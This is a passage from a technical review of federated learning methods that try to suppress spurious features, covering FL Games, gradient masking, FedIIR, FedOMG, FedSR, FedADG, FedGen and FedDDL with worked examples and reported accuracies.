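In the first game, B needs a weight of −1.2 to reach its target but must stop at −1. A then moves to its own limit, and the total stays at 0. In the second game, A reaches its limit while B can still adjust, so the total settles at B's target of 0.6. The game removes a correlation whose sign differs between the clients but only reduces one whose sign is the same.

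Without the limits, the first game would never end. The total would jump between 0.8 and −0.4 while the weights grew from 0.8 and −1.2 to 2.0 and −2.4 and beyond. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, prove that an unlimited game between two clients has an equilibrium only if their targets are equal. With limits there is always one, and for each feature the total weight is

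$$\bar w=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the two targets have opposite signs,}\\ \text{the target closer to zero} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both games in the table match this formula. The theorem covers linear regression. It assumes that the limits are wide enough to include each client's target and that any feature on which the clients disagree is uncorrelated with all the other features. Under these conditions, the clients reach the equilibrium by taking turns, though this takes longer when the limits are wide or the targets are close together.

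The regression paper proves, under similar conditions, that the game's weights are closer to the ideal ones than ERM's when a hidden common cause links the spurious features to the label. Two clients are enough for this result, whereas IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions. In one simulation outside the theorem's conditions, the ideal weights were 1 on a true cause and 0 on a by-product of the label. The limited game gave 0.95 and 0.05, IRM gave 0.63 and 0.44, and ERM gave 0.34 and 0.67. This was an easy case for the game, however, because the label at one client had so little noise that the by-product added almost no information, so that client's target weight for it was close to zero.

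The shape-and-colour clients are harder, because colour strongly predicts the label at both. If they play the game with linear classifiers, the usual classification loss and wide limits, the equilibrium has a weight of about 1.34 on colour and 0.90 on shape, compared with 1.73 and 1.10 for pooled training. The model still predicts from colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so its accuracy at the unseen client is still 10%.

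With an odd number of clients, the game settles at the median target, provided that the median lies within the limits. For example, if five clients have the same limits, four with a target of 0.8 and one with −0.4, the equilibrium total is 0.8. The weights could be 0.45 at each of the four and −1 at the fifth. Pooled regression would give 0.56 if the clients had equally many examples and the feature varied equally at each. A shortcut that holds at most hospitals can therefore end up with more weight than under averaging.

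### Oscillation and the stopping rule

Neural networks don't reach an equilibrium in practice. When Ahuja and colleagues let each environment take a gradient step in turn, training accuracy rose at first and then began to oscillate. On the coloured clothing images, it alternated between about 88%, when the predictions were strongly correlated with colour, and about 75%, when the correlation was close to zero. The two classifiers had learned colour weights of opposite sign, like the players in the one-feature game. When their average relied heavily on colour, most of its errors were on images with misleading colours, and training on those errors strengthened the classifier that opposed colour. In the next turn, the other environment, where colour was more reliable, pushed the average back towards colour.

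They stopped training once the accuracy dropped below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The final model therefore comes from the phase of the oscillation in which colour mattered least. It is unlikely to be an equilibrium, because colour predicts the label in both training environments and neither classifier's target for it is zero. The stopping rule also requires knowing roughly how accurate a model without the shortcut would be. The designers of Colored MNIST know that this is at most 75%, but a group of hospitals would not have an equivalent figure for their own data.

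On Colored MNIST, the variant with a fixed representation scored 59.9% in the unseen environment, and the variant with a trained representation scored 49.1%. IRM scored 62.8%, but its results varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 9.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the fixed variant). A network trained on the same digits without colour scored 71.4%.

### How FL Games works

Turn-taking is slow when every turn requires communication, so Gupta and colleagues changed the algorithm in three ways. Two kinds of round alternate.

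1. In a representation round, each client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to $\Phi$, using the current averaged classifier and its entire dataset. IRM Games used a small batch for this step. The clients send their gradients to the server, which averages them with weights proportional to the clients' numbers of examples and takes one step. The fixed variant skips this round.
2. In a classifier round, all clients update their classifiers at the same time instead of in turn, each with one batch of data.
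3. During that update, a client does not respond only to the other clients' latest classifiers. A *buffer* holds each client's most recent classifiers (five in the experiments), and their average also enters the prediction, which dampens sudden swings.
4. Each client's new classifier goes to all the other clients and into the buffer, where it replaces the oldest one.

With $\mathcal B_p$ for client $p$'s buffer and $w^p_j$ for the classifiers in it, client $k$'s objective in step 3 is

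$$\min_{\bar w}\ R^k\Big(\tfrac1K\Big[\bar w+\sum_{q\ne k}w^q+\sum_{p\ne k}\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal B_p|}\sum_j w^p_j\Big]\circ\Phi\Big).$$

This formula includes the other clients twice, through their current classifiers and their past ones, but still divides by $K$. Each client therefore trains a combination that differs from the average used for prediction, and the proof that equilibria are invariant predictors does not apply to this game. Gupta and colleagues leave the theory of the buffered game to future work.

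The exchange also reveals more than FedAvg does, because every hospital receives every other hospital's classifier, not just an average. In the fixed variant, that classifier is the whole network. A client needs only the sum of the others' contributions to play the game, and the server could compute and send that sum.

All three changes improved speed or stability on Colored MNIST. When Gupta and colleagues increased the number of clients from 2 to 10, the turn-taking version needed far more rounds, while the simultaneous version avoided this increase and was about as accurate or better. With the buffer, oscillations occurred roughly every 50 rounds instead of at every step. Together with the buffer, full-dataset gradients for the representation roughly halved the number of rounds.

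### What FL Games learned

The table gives the accuracy of the four simultaneous variants, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The ideal is 75% everywhere.

| Variant | Colored MNIST: training / unseen client | Colored Fashion MNIST: training / unseen client | Spurious CIFAR-10: training / unseen client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed representation | 58.0 / 67.1 | 71.7 / 69.7 | 55.1 / 52.1 |
| Fixed, with buffer | 61.1 / 67.2 | 72.8 / 71.4 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
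| Trained representation | 52.9 / 68.3 | 66.3 / 69.9 | 50.4 / 50.4 |
| Trained, with buffer and full gradients | 63.1 / 65.7 | 71.9 / 69.4 | 45.8 / 49.9 |

FedAvg scored about 13% at all three unseen clients, so the game stopped the networks from following the misleading clue. On Colored MNIST, however, every variant did better at the unseen client than in training, whereas an invariant predictor would score the same at every client.

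Colour agrees with the label in 85% of training images and 10% of the unseen client's. If a model's accuracy on images with matching colours is the same in both places, and likewise for images with mismatched colours, then the training score of 52.9% and the unseen client's score of 68.3% imply an accuracy of about 50% on matching images and 70% on mismatched ones. This network had over-corrected and used colour in the opposite direction. Such a model looks good at a client where the colours are reversed, but it would score only about 60% at a client where colour and label are unrelated. The variant with the buffer and full gradients was much closer to invariant, with 63% and 66% on the two groups.

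The CIFAR-10 scores are close to guessing. This dataset has four kinds of vehicle and five kinds of animal, and a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a model that always answered "animal" would score about 52.8%, slightly more than the best variant's 52.1%. The networks had stopped using the black patch but had learned almost nothing about the objects. Gupta and colleagues reported a best score of 54.7% in a revised version of the paper, which is still close to that baseline.

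When Gupta and colleagues let each client take more gradient steps before communicating, up to a full pass through its data, training converged smoothly but accuracy at the unseen client fell. The extra steps brought each client's update closer to an exact best response. The drop in accuracy therefore fits the one-feature game, where the exact equilibrium keeps part of any correlation that has the same sign everywhere. It also suggests that the better scores with fewer steps came partly from stopping noisy training at a favourable moment. Since local steps save communication, a federation using FL Games would have to choose between low communication and accuracy at new sites.

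Every dataset in these experiments was artificial, and the main comparisons had only two training clients. The revised version added a fourth dataset, coloured geometric shapes, on which the best variant reached 68.9% at the unseen client and none of the standard federated methods exceeded 25.2%. The breast-screening hospitals only motivated the method, and both versions end with a plan to test it on medical data.

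### Later tests and uses

Bou Chaaya, Samarakoon and Bennis (2023), in *Federated Learning Games for Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces via Causal Representations*, applied FL Games to wireless networks. Their clients are panels that reflect radio signals towards a receiver, and the model picks one of two reflection settings from measurements of the radio channel. They simulated two training environments and one unseen environment, which differed in the spacing of the panel's elements and the likely positions of the receiver. FL Games was about 15% more accurate than the existing methods in the unseen environment. They left out the buffer because the oscillations were negligible, which may mean that the clients disagreed little. The spacing in the unseen environment was also between the two training spacings, so this part of the shift was milder than a reversed correlation.

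In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained IRM Games and other invariance methods centrally on Colored MNIST and tested them in 19 environments, where the share of images with mismatched colours ranged from 5% to 95%. At the usual test point of 90%, IRM Games beat both IRMv1 and Fishr, a method that compares gradients across environments, but below 40% it was the worst of the three. Its accuracy varied by 8.8 points between its best and worst environments, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single reversed test environment gives a false sense of invariance, and the main results for FL Games rely on such a test.

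Part of the problem was the training procedure. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 50,000 images to about 1,000, the gap for IRM Games shrank to 1.7 points and its average accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.7%. But large batches cannot explain the over-correction in FL Games, which used batches of only 256 images.

IRM Games had no advantage over ERM on photographs when Zhang and colleagues compared their average accuracy across test environments. The three collections they used were CelebA, where the task is to recognise a smile and hair colour is the misleading clue; VLCS, which combines pictures from different sources; and PACS, which combines pictures in different styles.

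| Method | CelebA | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.4 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| IRM Games | 72.2 | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| BLOC-IRM | 73.4 | 63.6 | 70.3 |

Zhang and colleagues revised the game into BLOC-IRM. Each environment still trains a classifier, but the average of these classifiers has to serve as one shared classifier, with a penalty for each environment where it is not optimal. BLOC-IRM beat ERM by less than one point on each collection, and it brings back the penalty that IRM Games was meant to avoid.

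## Can agreement between clients' gradients reveal invariant features?

Comparing clients' gradients can reveal a shortcut that improves predictions at some clients and worsens them at others, but not one that helps every client, even if by different amounts. Checking for agreement can add less overhead than FL Games because a FedAvg server already has each client's update.

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of client A's and client B's losses at the shared model. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_A$ changes B's loss by about $-\eta\,g_A^\top g_B$. If the gradients agree, meaning that $g_A^\top g_B$ is positive, the step lowers both losses, so it probably strengthens a feature that predicts the label at both clients. If the product is negative, the step lowers A's loss but raises B's, probably through a feature whose link with the label is specific to A.

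*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows showing the moves, and the other has handwritten solutions. A learner could solve every puzzle by following the arrows and the notes, without learning chess. Averaging the gradients from the two books allows this, because a pattern that helps with only one book remains in the average. The paper compares averaging to a logical OR and proposes a logical AND, which changes a parameter only if the environments' gradients agree on the direction.

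### Gradient masking

Let $g_{k,j}$ be the gradient for parameter $j$ at client $k$, with $K$ clients in total. The *agreement score*

$$A_j=\Big|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(g_{k,j})\Big|$$

runs from 0, when the signs are evenly split, to 1, when they are all the same. The *AND-mask* keeps the average gradient if $A_j$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and replaces it with zero otherwise. The table applies it to two parameters, $a$ and $b$, at five clients of equal size.

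| Parameter | Gradients at the five clients | Average | Agreement score | Masked gradient, $\tau=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| $b$ | 2.0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 |

FedAvg would change $b$ because the first client's gradient is so large, although the change would raise the loss at the other four. The mask prevents this only if its threshold is high enough. With five clients and no gradient of exactly zero, the score can only be 1, 0.6 or 0.2, so a threshold of 0.8 requires all five gradients to have the same sign. A threshold of 0.5 would let $b$ change in the direction that lowers the loss only at the first client, because the score does not account for whether the average gradient has the same sign as the majority.

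The mask is good at suppressing patterns that the environments do not share. If the gradients are purely random, averaging reduces the squared size of the update in proportion to the number of environments, while the mask reduces it exponentially. In an experiment that treated every CIFAR-10 training image as its own environment and gave the images random labels, the mask stopped the network from memorising those labels.

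Tenison, Francis and Rish (2021), in *Gradient-Masked Federated Optimization*, added the AND-mask to FedAvg and reported better accuracy on new distributions, especially when the clients' data differed. Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, computed the signs from each client's whole update after local training, not from single gradients. They also replaced the hard mask with a soft one, which multiplies the averaged update by $A_j$ when the score is below $\tau$. In their tests, the hard mask reached about the same accuracy as the soft one but needed more rounds when the clients' data differed.

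They chose $\tau=0.4$ after searching over thresholds. In the five-client example, the soft mask would reduce the update of $b$ from 0.20 to 0.12 with $\tau=0.8$, but would leave it at 0.20 with $\tau=0.4$. With five clients and $\tau=0.4$, the mask dampens only the parameters on which the clients split three to two.

Tenison and colleagues tested masking on ten classes of coloured digits, pairing colours with digits differently at each training client and differently again in the test data. When each client also held only two of the ten digits, masking raised FedAvg's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.2% with ten clients. With 500 clients, ten of them taking part in each round, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.2%. FedAvg's high scores suggest this was an easy case, since colour pairings that differ between clients partly cancel in the average. FedAvg did far worse on Gupta and colleagues' coloured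 digits, where colour was correlated with the label in the same direction at both training clients.

### FedIIR: from disagreement to a penalty

Masking acts on the server after the clients have trained, whereas FedIIR, a method by Guo and colleagues, changes the training itself. The method aims to reduce the prediction disagreement, the part of their generalisation bound that measures the gap between clients' best classifiers. Finding each client's best classifier in every round would take too long, so they use the result of a single gradient step instead.

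Let $\omega$ be the classifier's parameters, $\theta$ all the model's parameters and $w(z;\omega)$ the prediction for features $z$. A step of size 1 at client $c$ gives $\omega_c=\omega-\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta)$. To first order, the prediction becomes $w(z;\omega)-\nabla_\omega w(z;\omega)^\top\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta)$. In the difference between two clients' predictions the term $w(z;\omega)$ cancels, which leaves

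$$|w(z;\omega_c)-w(z;\omega_{c'})|\ \lesssim\ \|\nabla_\omega w(z;\omega)\|\;\|\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta)-\nabla_\omega R_{c'}(\theta)\|.$$

The last factor involves only gradients, which clients can share without sharing data or features. Comparing every pair of clients would be awkward in a federation, so FedIIR compares each client's gradient with the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_c\Big[R_c(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta)-\nabla_\omega R(\theta)\|^2\Big],$$

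where $R$ is the average loss and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. If training reaches a point where the average gradient is zero and all clients' classifier gradients are equal, each of them is zero. No client could then improve the classifier by a small change, which is a local form of IRM's constraint. One round works as follows.

1. The server picks a sample of clients and sends them the current model.
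2. Each client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the classifier, using all its data. The average of these gradients is the reference $g_\omega$, which every sampled client needs before it starts training.
3. Each client takes $K$ local steps. For a batch $\zeta$, it follows the gradient of $R_c(\theta;\zeta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_\omega R_c(\theta;\zeta)-g_\omega\|^2$. The penalty already contains a gradient, so this step needs second derivatives. The reference stays fixed while the local model moves.
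4. Each client returns the change in its model, and the server adds the average change to the shared model.

With $\gamma=0$ and no reference gradient, the method is FedAvg. Each round, it adds one pass over each client's data and an exchange of the classifier's gradients, which are small because the classifier is only the last few layers.

The shape-and-colour example shows how large $\gamma$ may have to be. For the original clients A and B, the pooled model has an average loss of 0.354 and a penalty of about $0.001\gamma$. A model whose representation keeps only shape has a loss of 0.562 and no penalty, so it has the lower objective only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 200. This figure doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose classifiers have many more parameters and larger gradients, but the penalty must still outweigh the reduction in training loss from using the shortcut, as in IRMv1.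 A network with a linear classifier can also shrink the penalty without changing any prediction by halving its features and doubling the classifier's weights.

Guo and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ between 0.0005 and 0.01. In a test with 50 clients, values from 0.0001 to 0.01 beat FedAvg, but 0.1 did worse than FedAvg. They explain that a larger penalty needs smaller local steps to converge, so the learning rate must be adjusted when $\gamma$ is raised.

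### What FedIIR gained

Guo and colleagues tested FedIIR on digits rotated by different angles, on the VLCS and PACS picture collections, and on OfficeHome, which contains 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles. They held out one domain at a time for testing and chose the final model using only data from the training domains. With one client per training domain, FedIIR's average accuracy was 81.1%, versus 80.6% for FedAvg. FedIIR beat FedAvg on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, but FedADG, another method, did slightly better than FedIIR on VLCS.

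With 50 clients, few of which took part in each round, FedIIR reached 77.0% and FedAvg 71.3%. The largest gain was on VLCS, from 65.0% to 74.1%. The 5.7-point gap is weaker evidence about invariance than its size suggests, because the extra clients added no new environments. FedIIR also learned faster, particularly in the first 50 of the 100 rounds, so much of its advantage may come from stabilising training when few clients take part. The half-point gain with one client per domain is a better estimate of what alignment adds. None of these datasets contains a deliberately planted shortcut, so the results don't show whether FedIIR would ignore one.

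### Matching updates on the server

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient*, leave the clients' side of FedAvg unchanged. In their method, FedOMG, each client $k$ returns its usual update $g_k$, and the server computes the average $\bar g$. It then searches near $\bar g$ for the update that most helps the client it helps least:

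$$\max_g\ \min_k\ g^\top g_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|g-\bar g\|\le\kappa\|\bar g\|.$$

The lowest product over the clients equals the lowest over all weighted averages $g_\Gamma=\sum_k\gamma_kg_k$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The server therefore only needs to find one weight per client, not a value for each of the model's millions of parameters:

$$\Gamma^*=\arg\min_\Gamma\ g_\Gamma^\top\bar g+\kappa\|\bar g\|\,\|g_\Gamma\|,\qquad g=\bar g+\kappa\|\bar g\|\,\frac{g_{\Gamma^*}}{\|g_{\Gamma^*}\|}.$$

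This needs no second derivatives and no communication beyond FedAvg's. With $\kappa=0$ the method is FedAvg, and the best results came at about $\kappa=0.5$.

If $a$ and $b$ from the earlier table are a model's only parameters and the numbers there are the clients' updates, FedAvg's update is (0.44, 0.20). This average helps the third client least, and FedOMG puts all the weight on that client's update, (0.3, −0.4). FedOMG's update is then (0.585, 0.007), so $b$ hardly changes, although the server never checks any signs. FedOMG can't always keep such a parameter nearly unchanged, because with $\kappa=0.5$ its update can differ from FedAvg's by at most half the length of FedAvg's update.

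The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains, in per cent, as Nguyen and colleagues report it.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.1 | 82.7 | 63.5 |
| FedIIR | 76.6 | 83.7 | 64.4 |
| FedOMG | 82.0 | 88.4 | 70.0 |
| FedIIR with FedOMG's server step | 77.5 | 85.2 | 66.5 |

These gains are much larger than FedIIR's, but the comparison may be uneven. Nguyen and colleagues probably reused Guo and colleagues' published FedIIR scores on VLCS and PACS, since both the scores and the spread between runs match exactly. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, clients trained for one epoch per round, not five. Combining the two methods also did worse than FedOMG alone, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to overlap between the methods' aims. Overlap would explain a small gain but not a loss of 3.2 to 4.5 points.

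Part of FedOMG's benefit may come from balancing the domains. When photographs were the unseen domain in PACS, FedAvg's combined update was far more similar to the update from the sketches than to those from the paintings and cartoons, while FedOMG's was about equally similar to all three.

### A penalty without a comparison

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence*, object that FedIIR adds communication, which matters for small devices with poor connections. Their method, FedIPG, has no shared reference. Client $i$ minimises

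$$R_i(w)+\lambda\,\big(\nabla R_i(w)^\top w\big)^2,$$

where $w$ stands for all the model's parameters. The product $\nabla R_i(w)^\top w$ is the rate at which the loss changes when all the parameters grow by the same factor. In a linear model this is the same as multiplying the predictions by a constant, so the penalty is IRMv1's, with the weaknesses that Kamath and colleagues found. It makes each client's loss insensitive to scale, but it does not compare the clients.

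FedIPG also lets unusual or slow clients leave before the main training and use the finished model afterwards. In Hao and colleagues' theory, a client benefits the others only if its gradient agrees well enough with the average gradient. This criterion applies the agreement idea to clients instead of parameters, and in the five-client example it would tend to exclude the first client. Excluding that client protects the others from its shortcut but also removes a difference that could show which features are spurious. Hao and colleagues report better OOD accuracy than existing methods on four datasets.

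### When agreement misleads

A shortcut passes tests of gradient agreement if it predicts the label in the same direction at every client. In the shape-and-colour example, with both weights starting at zero, the gradient for colour is −0.40 at A and −0.30 at B, and the gradient for shape is −0.25 at both. The signs agree for both features, and colour receives the larger update. With an AND-mask and small steps, colour's weight grows until its gradient at B changes sign, at a weight of just under 1.4. Shape's weight cannot exceed 1.10, so the model still follows colour and scores 10% at the unseen client. The game between classifiers has a similar outcome.

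The mask works better when the clients' gradients disagree from the start. If colour agrees with the label in 99% of pictures at A and 45% at B, the first gradients for colour's weight are −0.49 and +0.05. The mask then keeps that weight at zero, while averaging fully trained models gave a weight of 2.20.

The opposite error is to block a valid feature. Parameter $b$ in the five-client example looks like a shortcut, but its gradients could also come from a real marker of disease that matters mainly at the first hospital, for instance because that hospital treats children. If the other four gradients were pure noise, all five would have the same sign only one time in 16. The gradients for an invariant feature can also disagree across clients while the model relies on a spurious feature, as they do for shape at the pooled model.

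*SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) describes how noise aggravates these problems. A tiny, uncertain gradient counts as much as a large one, so a small disturbance can flip its sign and block a parameter's update. Suppose a feature is invariant but its gradient at each client is only as large as its standard error. Each client then measures the right sign 84% of the time, and five clients all do so only 42% of the time. *SAND-mask* also reports that the AND-mask creates "dead zones", regions where the mask blocks nearly every update. On a synthetic test with spirals, training escaped these regions only with momentum, the part of each step that carries over from earlier steps, and the result also depended on the starting parameters.

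Their SAND-mask replaces the yes-or-no decision with a gradual weight that depends on how closely the gradients agree in size as well as sign. It clearly improved accuracy on Colored MNIST but was only competitive with existing methods on other datasets. The size criterion would make $b$ look even more suspect, since the first client's gradient is at least five times as large as any other.

Local steps make clients' gradients even harder to compare. *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning* (Dandi, Barba and Jaggi, 2021) explains part of the reason. Suppose training takes a step of size $\alpha$ on batch $i$ and then one on batch $j$. The second step uses the gradient at the new point, which is approximately $\nabla f_j-\alpha\nabla^2f_j\nabla f_i$. Averaged over both orders, the extra term is $-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla(\nabla f_i^\top\nabla f_j)$, which moves the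 model towards points where the two gradients agree. Ordinary training on mixed data produces this alignment as a side effect. A FedAvg client takes its successive steps on its own batches, so it aligns the gradients of those batches with each other but not with the gradients of other clients.

FedGA has each client compute its gradients after shifting the model's parameters slightly, in proportion to the difference between the client's own gradient and the average gradient. This approximates a penalty like FedIIR's, applied to the whole model, without computing second derivatives. FedGA generalised better than FedAvg and SCAFFOLD in the paper's experiments.

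More local training is not always harmful. In the shape-and-colour example, clients that started from the pooled model and trained to convergence would return opposite changes for colour and none for shape, which is a clearer signal than their first gradients. But neural networks lack the unique optimum that this example has, and they can overfit a client's data. FedOMG's accuracy peaked at five local epochs per round and fell with more, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

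Agreement is also less reliable when few clients take part in a round. With two clients, the agreement score is either 0 or 1, and random gradients agree half the time. Tenison and colleagues ran single rounds with two of ten clients on clothing images. Averaged over only three trials, masking raised accuracy at the eight absent clients from 71.6% to 75.8% but lowered it at the two participants from 89.6% to 86.7%, since most parameters did not change. In a federation of 3,000 writers, masking improved FedAvg's accuracy from 94.3% to 95.6% with 30 writers per round but reduced it from 96.2% to 95.6% with ten.

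FedIIR has the same problem with its reference gradient, which may come from only three clients. Guo and colleagues therefore use a moving average, in which the new reference is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the current round's gradient. This smooths out the sampling noise, but about half of the reference then comes from gradients that are at least 13 rounds old and were computed for earlier versions of the model. Ten hospitals that all take part in every round would not need this correction.

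Hospitals may also prefer FedIIR because it could be used with secure aggregation, a technique that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. FedIIR's server needs only averages, whereas masking and FedOMG require the server to see each client's update separately.

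## Can each client suppress spurious features itself, and what must it share?

A client can suppress a spurious feature by itself only if its method already includes some information about which features to distrust. At client A in the shape-and-colour example, colour matches the label in 90% of pictures and shape in 75%, and A cannot tell from its own data that colour is less trustworthy. Centralised methods avoid this problem by training an encoder (the part of a network that computes features) on several environments at once. Nguyen and colleagues built FedOMG around gradients because that approach does not work when each environment is at a different client. *FedAlign* (2025) also names the low diversity inside each client as an obstacle. A local penalty therefore needs either a reference that all clients share or an assumption about what spurious features look like.

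### Keeping less information: FedSR

Nguyen, Torr and Lim (2022), in *FedSR*, add two penalties to each client's loss and otherwise run FedAvg. They reason that a representation with little room for information will keep what the label requires and drop the rest, such as the background. With $z$ for the representation of an input $x$ with label $y$, client $i$ minimises

$$f_i+\alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|^2\big]+\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid y)\big)\big],$$

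where $f_i$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha_1,\alpha_2$ are the weights of the penalties. The $\alpha_1$ term keeps the feature values small. For the $\alpha_2$ term, the encoder outputs a normal distribution $p(z\mid x)$ instead of a fixed vector, and the model learns one reference distribution $r(z\mid y)$ per label. The KL divergence measures how far the two are apart. Its average is an upper limit on how much $z$ reveals about the input beyond the label.

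Both penalties pull every client's features towards the same target, which aligns them without comparing them across clients. On PACS, FedSR averaged 83.7% accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 80.3% for FedAvg. The size penalty alone reached 83.1% and the KL penalty alone 81.7%, so shrinking the features gave most of the gain on its own.

FedSR works against shortcuts only if they carry information that the label does not require. In the running example, colour carries less of this extra information than shape does. If the representation can pass on just one of the two features, colour adds 0.47 bits beyond the label at A and 0.72 bits at B, while shape adds 0.81 bits at both because it disagrees with the label more often. The KL penalty is therefore lower for colour, which also predicts the label better. The difference between A's and B's colours raises the penalty by only about 0.015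 bits, too little to change this.

The PACS result does not contradict this, because a picture's style in PACS is a weak predictor of what it shows. Such tests also do little to distinguish between methods. FedCD, from *Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization*, targets spurious correlations directly, but on unseen styles it beat FedSR by only 1.3 points on average and scored lower on one style.

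### Matching a shared reference: FedADG

FedSR's reference distribution is a simple normal distribution. *Federated Learning with Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedADG, in which the clients train a more flexible reference distribution. FedADG includes a generator $G$, a small network that turns random numbers and a label into an artificial feature vector. Each client also trains a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a feature vector came from the generator. In each round, a client does the following.

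1. It trains the feature extractor $F$ and the classifier on its labelled data.
2. It trains $D$ to tell the features of real images from generated ones, and trains $F$ to fool $D$ by minimising $0.85\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-D(F(x)\mid y))^2\big]+0.15\,\mathcal L_{\text{err}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{err}}$ is the classification loss. It also updates $G$.
3. It sends $F$, $G$ and the classifier to the server for averaging, and keeps $D$.

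If no client's discriminator can tell that client's features from generated ones, all clients have the same feature distribution for each label. Zhang, Lei and colleagues intend the generator to settle near the centre of the clients' features. However, the loss they give for $G$ rewards features that $D$ recognises as generated, which by itself would push the generated features away from the clients' features.

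Matching within each label suits hospitals with different prevalences. The shadow that appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others would appear in 34% of all patients at Mount Sinai's prevalence and 11% at the NIH's. A method that matches overall distributions, as FedSR's size penalty does, works against this difference even though it reflects only prevalence. FedADG matches within each label, so it has nothing to correct here, because the shadow is equally common at both hospitals among patients with pneumonia and among those without it.

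FedADG depends on real signs of disease looking the same at every hospital. If one hospital admits sicker patients, their shadows are larger, and matching pushes the model to discard the shadow's size. Matching can also fail to remove a shortcut. A network that recognises client A's pictures could misread the colour in one in eight of them. The colour it reads would then agree with the label 80% of the time at both clients, which meets the matching requirement exactly while keeping the shortcut.

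On PACS, Zhang, Lei and colleagues report 82.3% for FedADG and 77.9% for FedAvg. When Nguyen, Torr and Lim repeated the comparison with the same type of network, the scores were 81.2% and 80.3%. FedADG's gain over FedAvg fell from 4.4 points to 0.9, mostly because FedAvg scored higher in the repeat.

### A shared mask over features: FedGen

Venkateswaran, Isahagian and colleagues (2022), in *FedGen*, look for spurious features in the behaviour of the model's weights during training. They expect the weight on an invariant feature to settle and the weight on a spurious feature to keep changing. Each client holds a number $m_i$ for every input feature $i$ and updates it by

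$$m_i\leftarrow m_i+\bar v-\alpha\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of the feature's weight during local training, $\bar v$ is the average variance over all features and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The model multiplies each feature by $\sigma(m_i)$, a value between 0 and 1. A feature with a steady weight moves towards 1 and one with a changing weight towards 0. The local loss also contains a penalty like IRMv1's, and the server averages the masks along with the models, so a client can learn from the others' verdicts.

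Colour agrees with the label equally often in every batch at client A, so the comparison between clients has to come from the shared model. If a round starts from the pooled model, local training changes colour's weight at both clients and leaves shape's weight alone, so colour varies more. The algorithm is less selective than this suggests. It starts its running average of each weight at zero, so a large weight looks variable until the average catches up. Also, with $\alpha=1$ the changes to all the $m_i$ add up to zero, so some $m_i$ fall whenever the variances differ, even if no feature is spurious.

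In one test, Venkateswaran and colleagues added a punctuation mark to sentences with positive or negative sentiment. The mark agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. FedAvg scored 9.6% on the test sentences and FedGen 60.9%, close to the 62.5% FedAvg reached on data without the mark. Removing the mask, the scaling factor or the penalty brought FedGen's score back to 9.6%.

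The mark was a separate input feature, so the model could suppress it by changing one number. A scanner's trace on an X-ray spreads over many pixels that also show the lungs, so no single input represents it. Venkateswaran and colleagues also prove that FedGen's model is the best choice under the worst test distribution, but the proof assumes the masks have already separated invariant from spurious features.

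### Changing the background: FedDDL

If the designer already knows that backgrounds are spurious, a client can break their link with the label in its own data. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this with FedDDL. An existing object detector receives the label's name, such as "dog", and draws a box around the object. The client cuts the object out, sorts its background images into random groups, and produces new training pictures

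$$I_C=\Big[\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{I_B\in g}I_B\Big]\oplus T(I_O),$$

where the bracket is the average of the backgrounds in group $g$, and $T(I_O)$ is the object after a random rotation, flip or change of size. The $\oplus$ stands for pasting one onto the other. Qi and colleagues present this as a form of back-door adjustment, the correction that ATLAS approximates with prototypes.

FedDDL also uses prototypes, which each client computes by averaging the features of its cut-out objects in each class. The clients send their prototypes to the server, which averages them by class. In later rounds, each client's loss pulls features toward the shared prototype of their own class and away from those of other classes.

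Qi and colleagues tested FedDDL with seven clients on photographs of ten kinds of animal, training on seven backgrounds per animal and testing on the others. FedDDL scored 62.6%, FedAvg with only the new pictures added scored 57.8%, and FedAvg alone scored 52.8%. When they hid the animals, FedAvg's model predicted "dog" from the grass with high confidence. A model trained with swapped backgrounds spread its predictions much more evenly over the classes.

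This is stronger evidence than results on PACS that the method suppresses shortcuts, because the training data linked animals to scenery. The method depends on knowing in advance that the scenery is irrelevant and having a tool that can separate it from the object. For pneumonia, such a tool would have to find the disease, which is the task itself, and the scanner's texture covers the whole image, including the diseased tissue. Qi and colleagues leave attributes that cannot be directly separated to future work.

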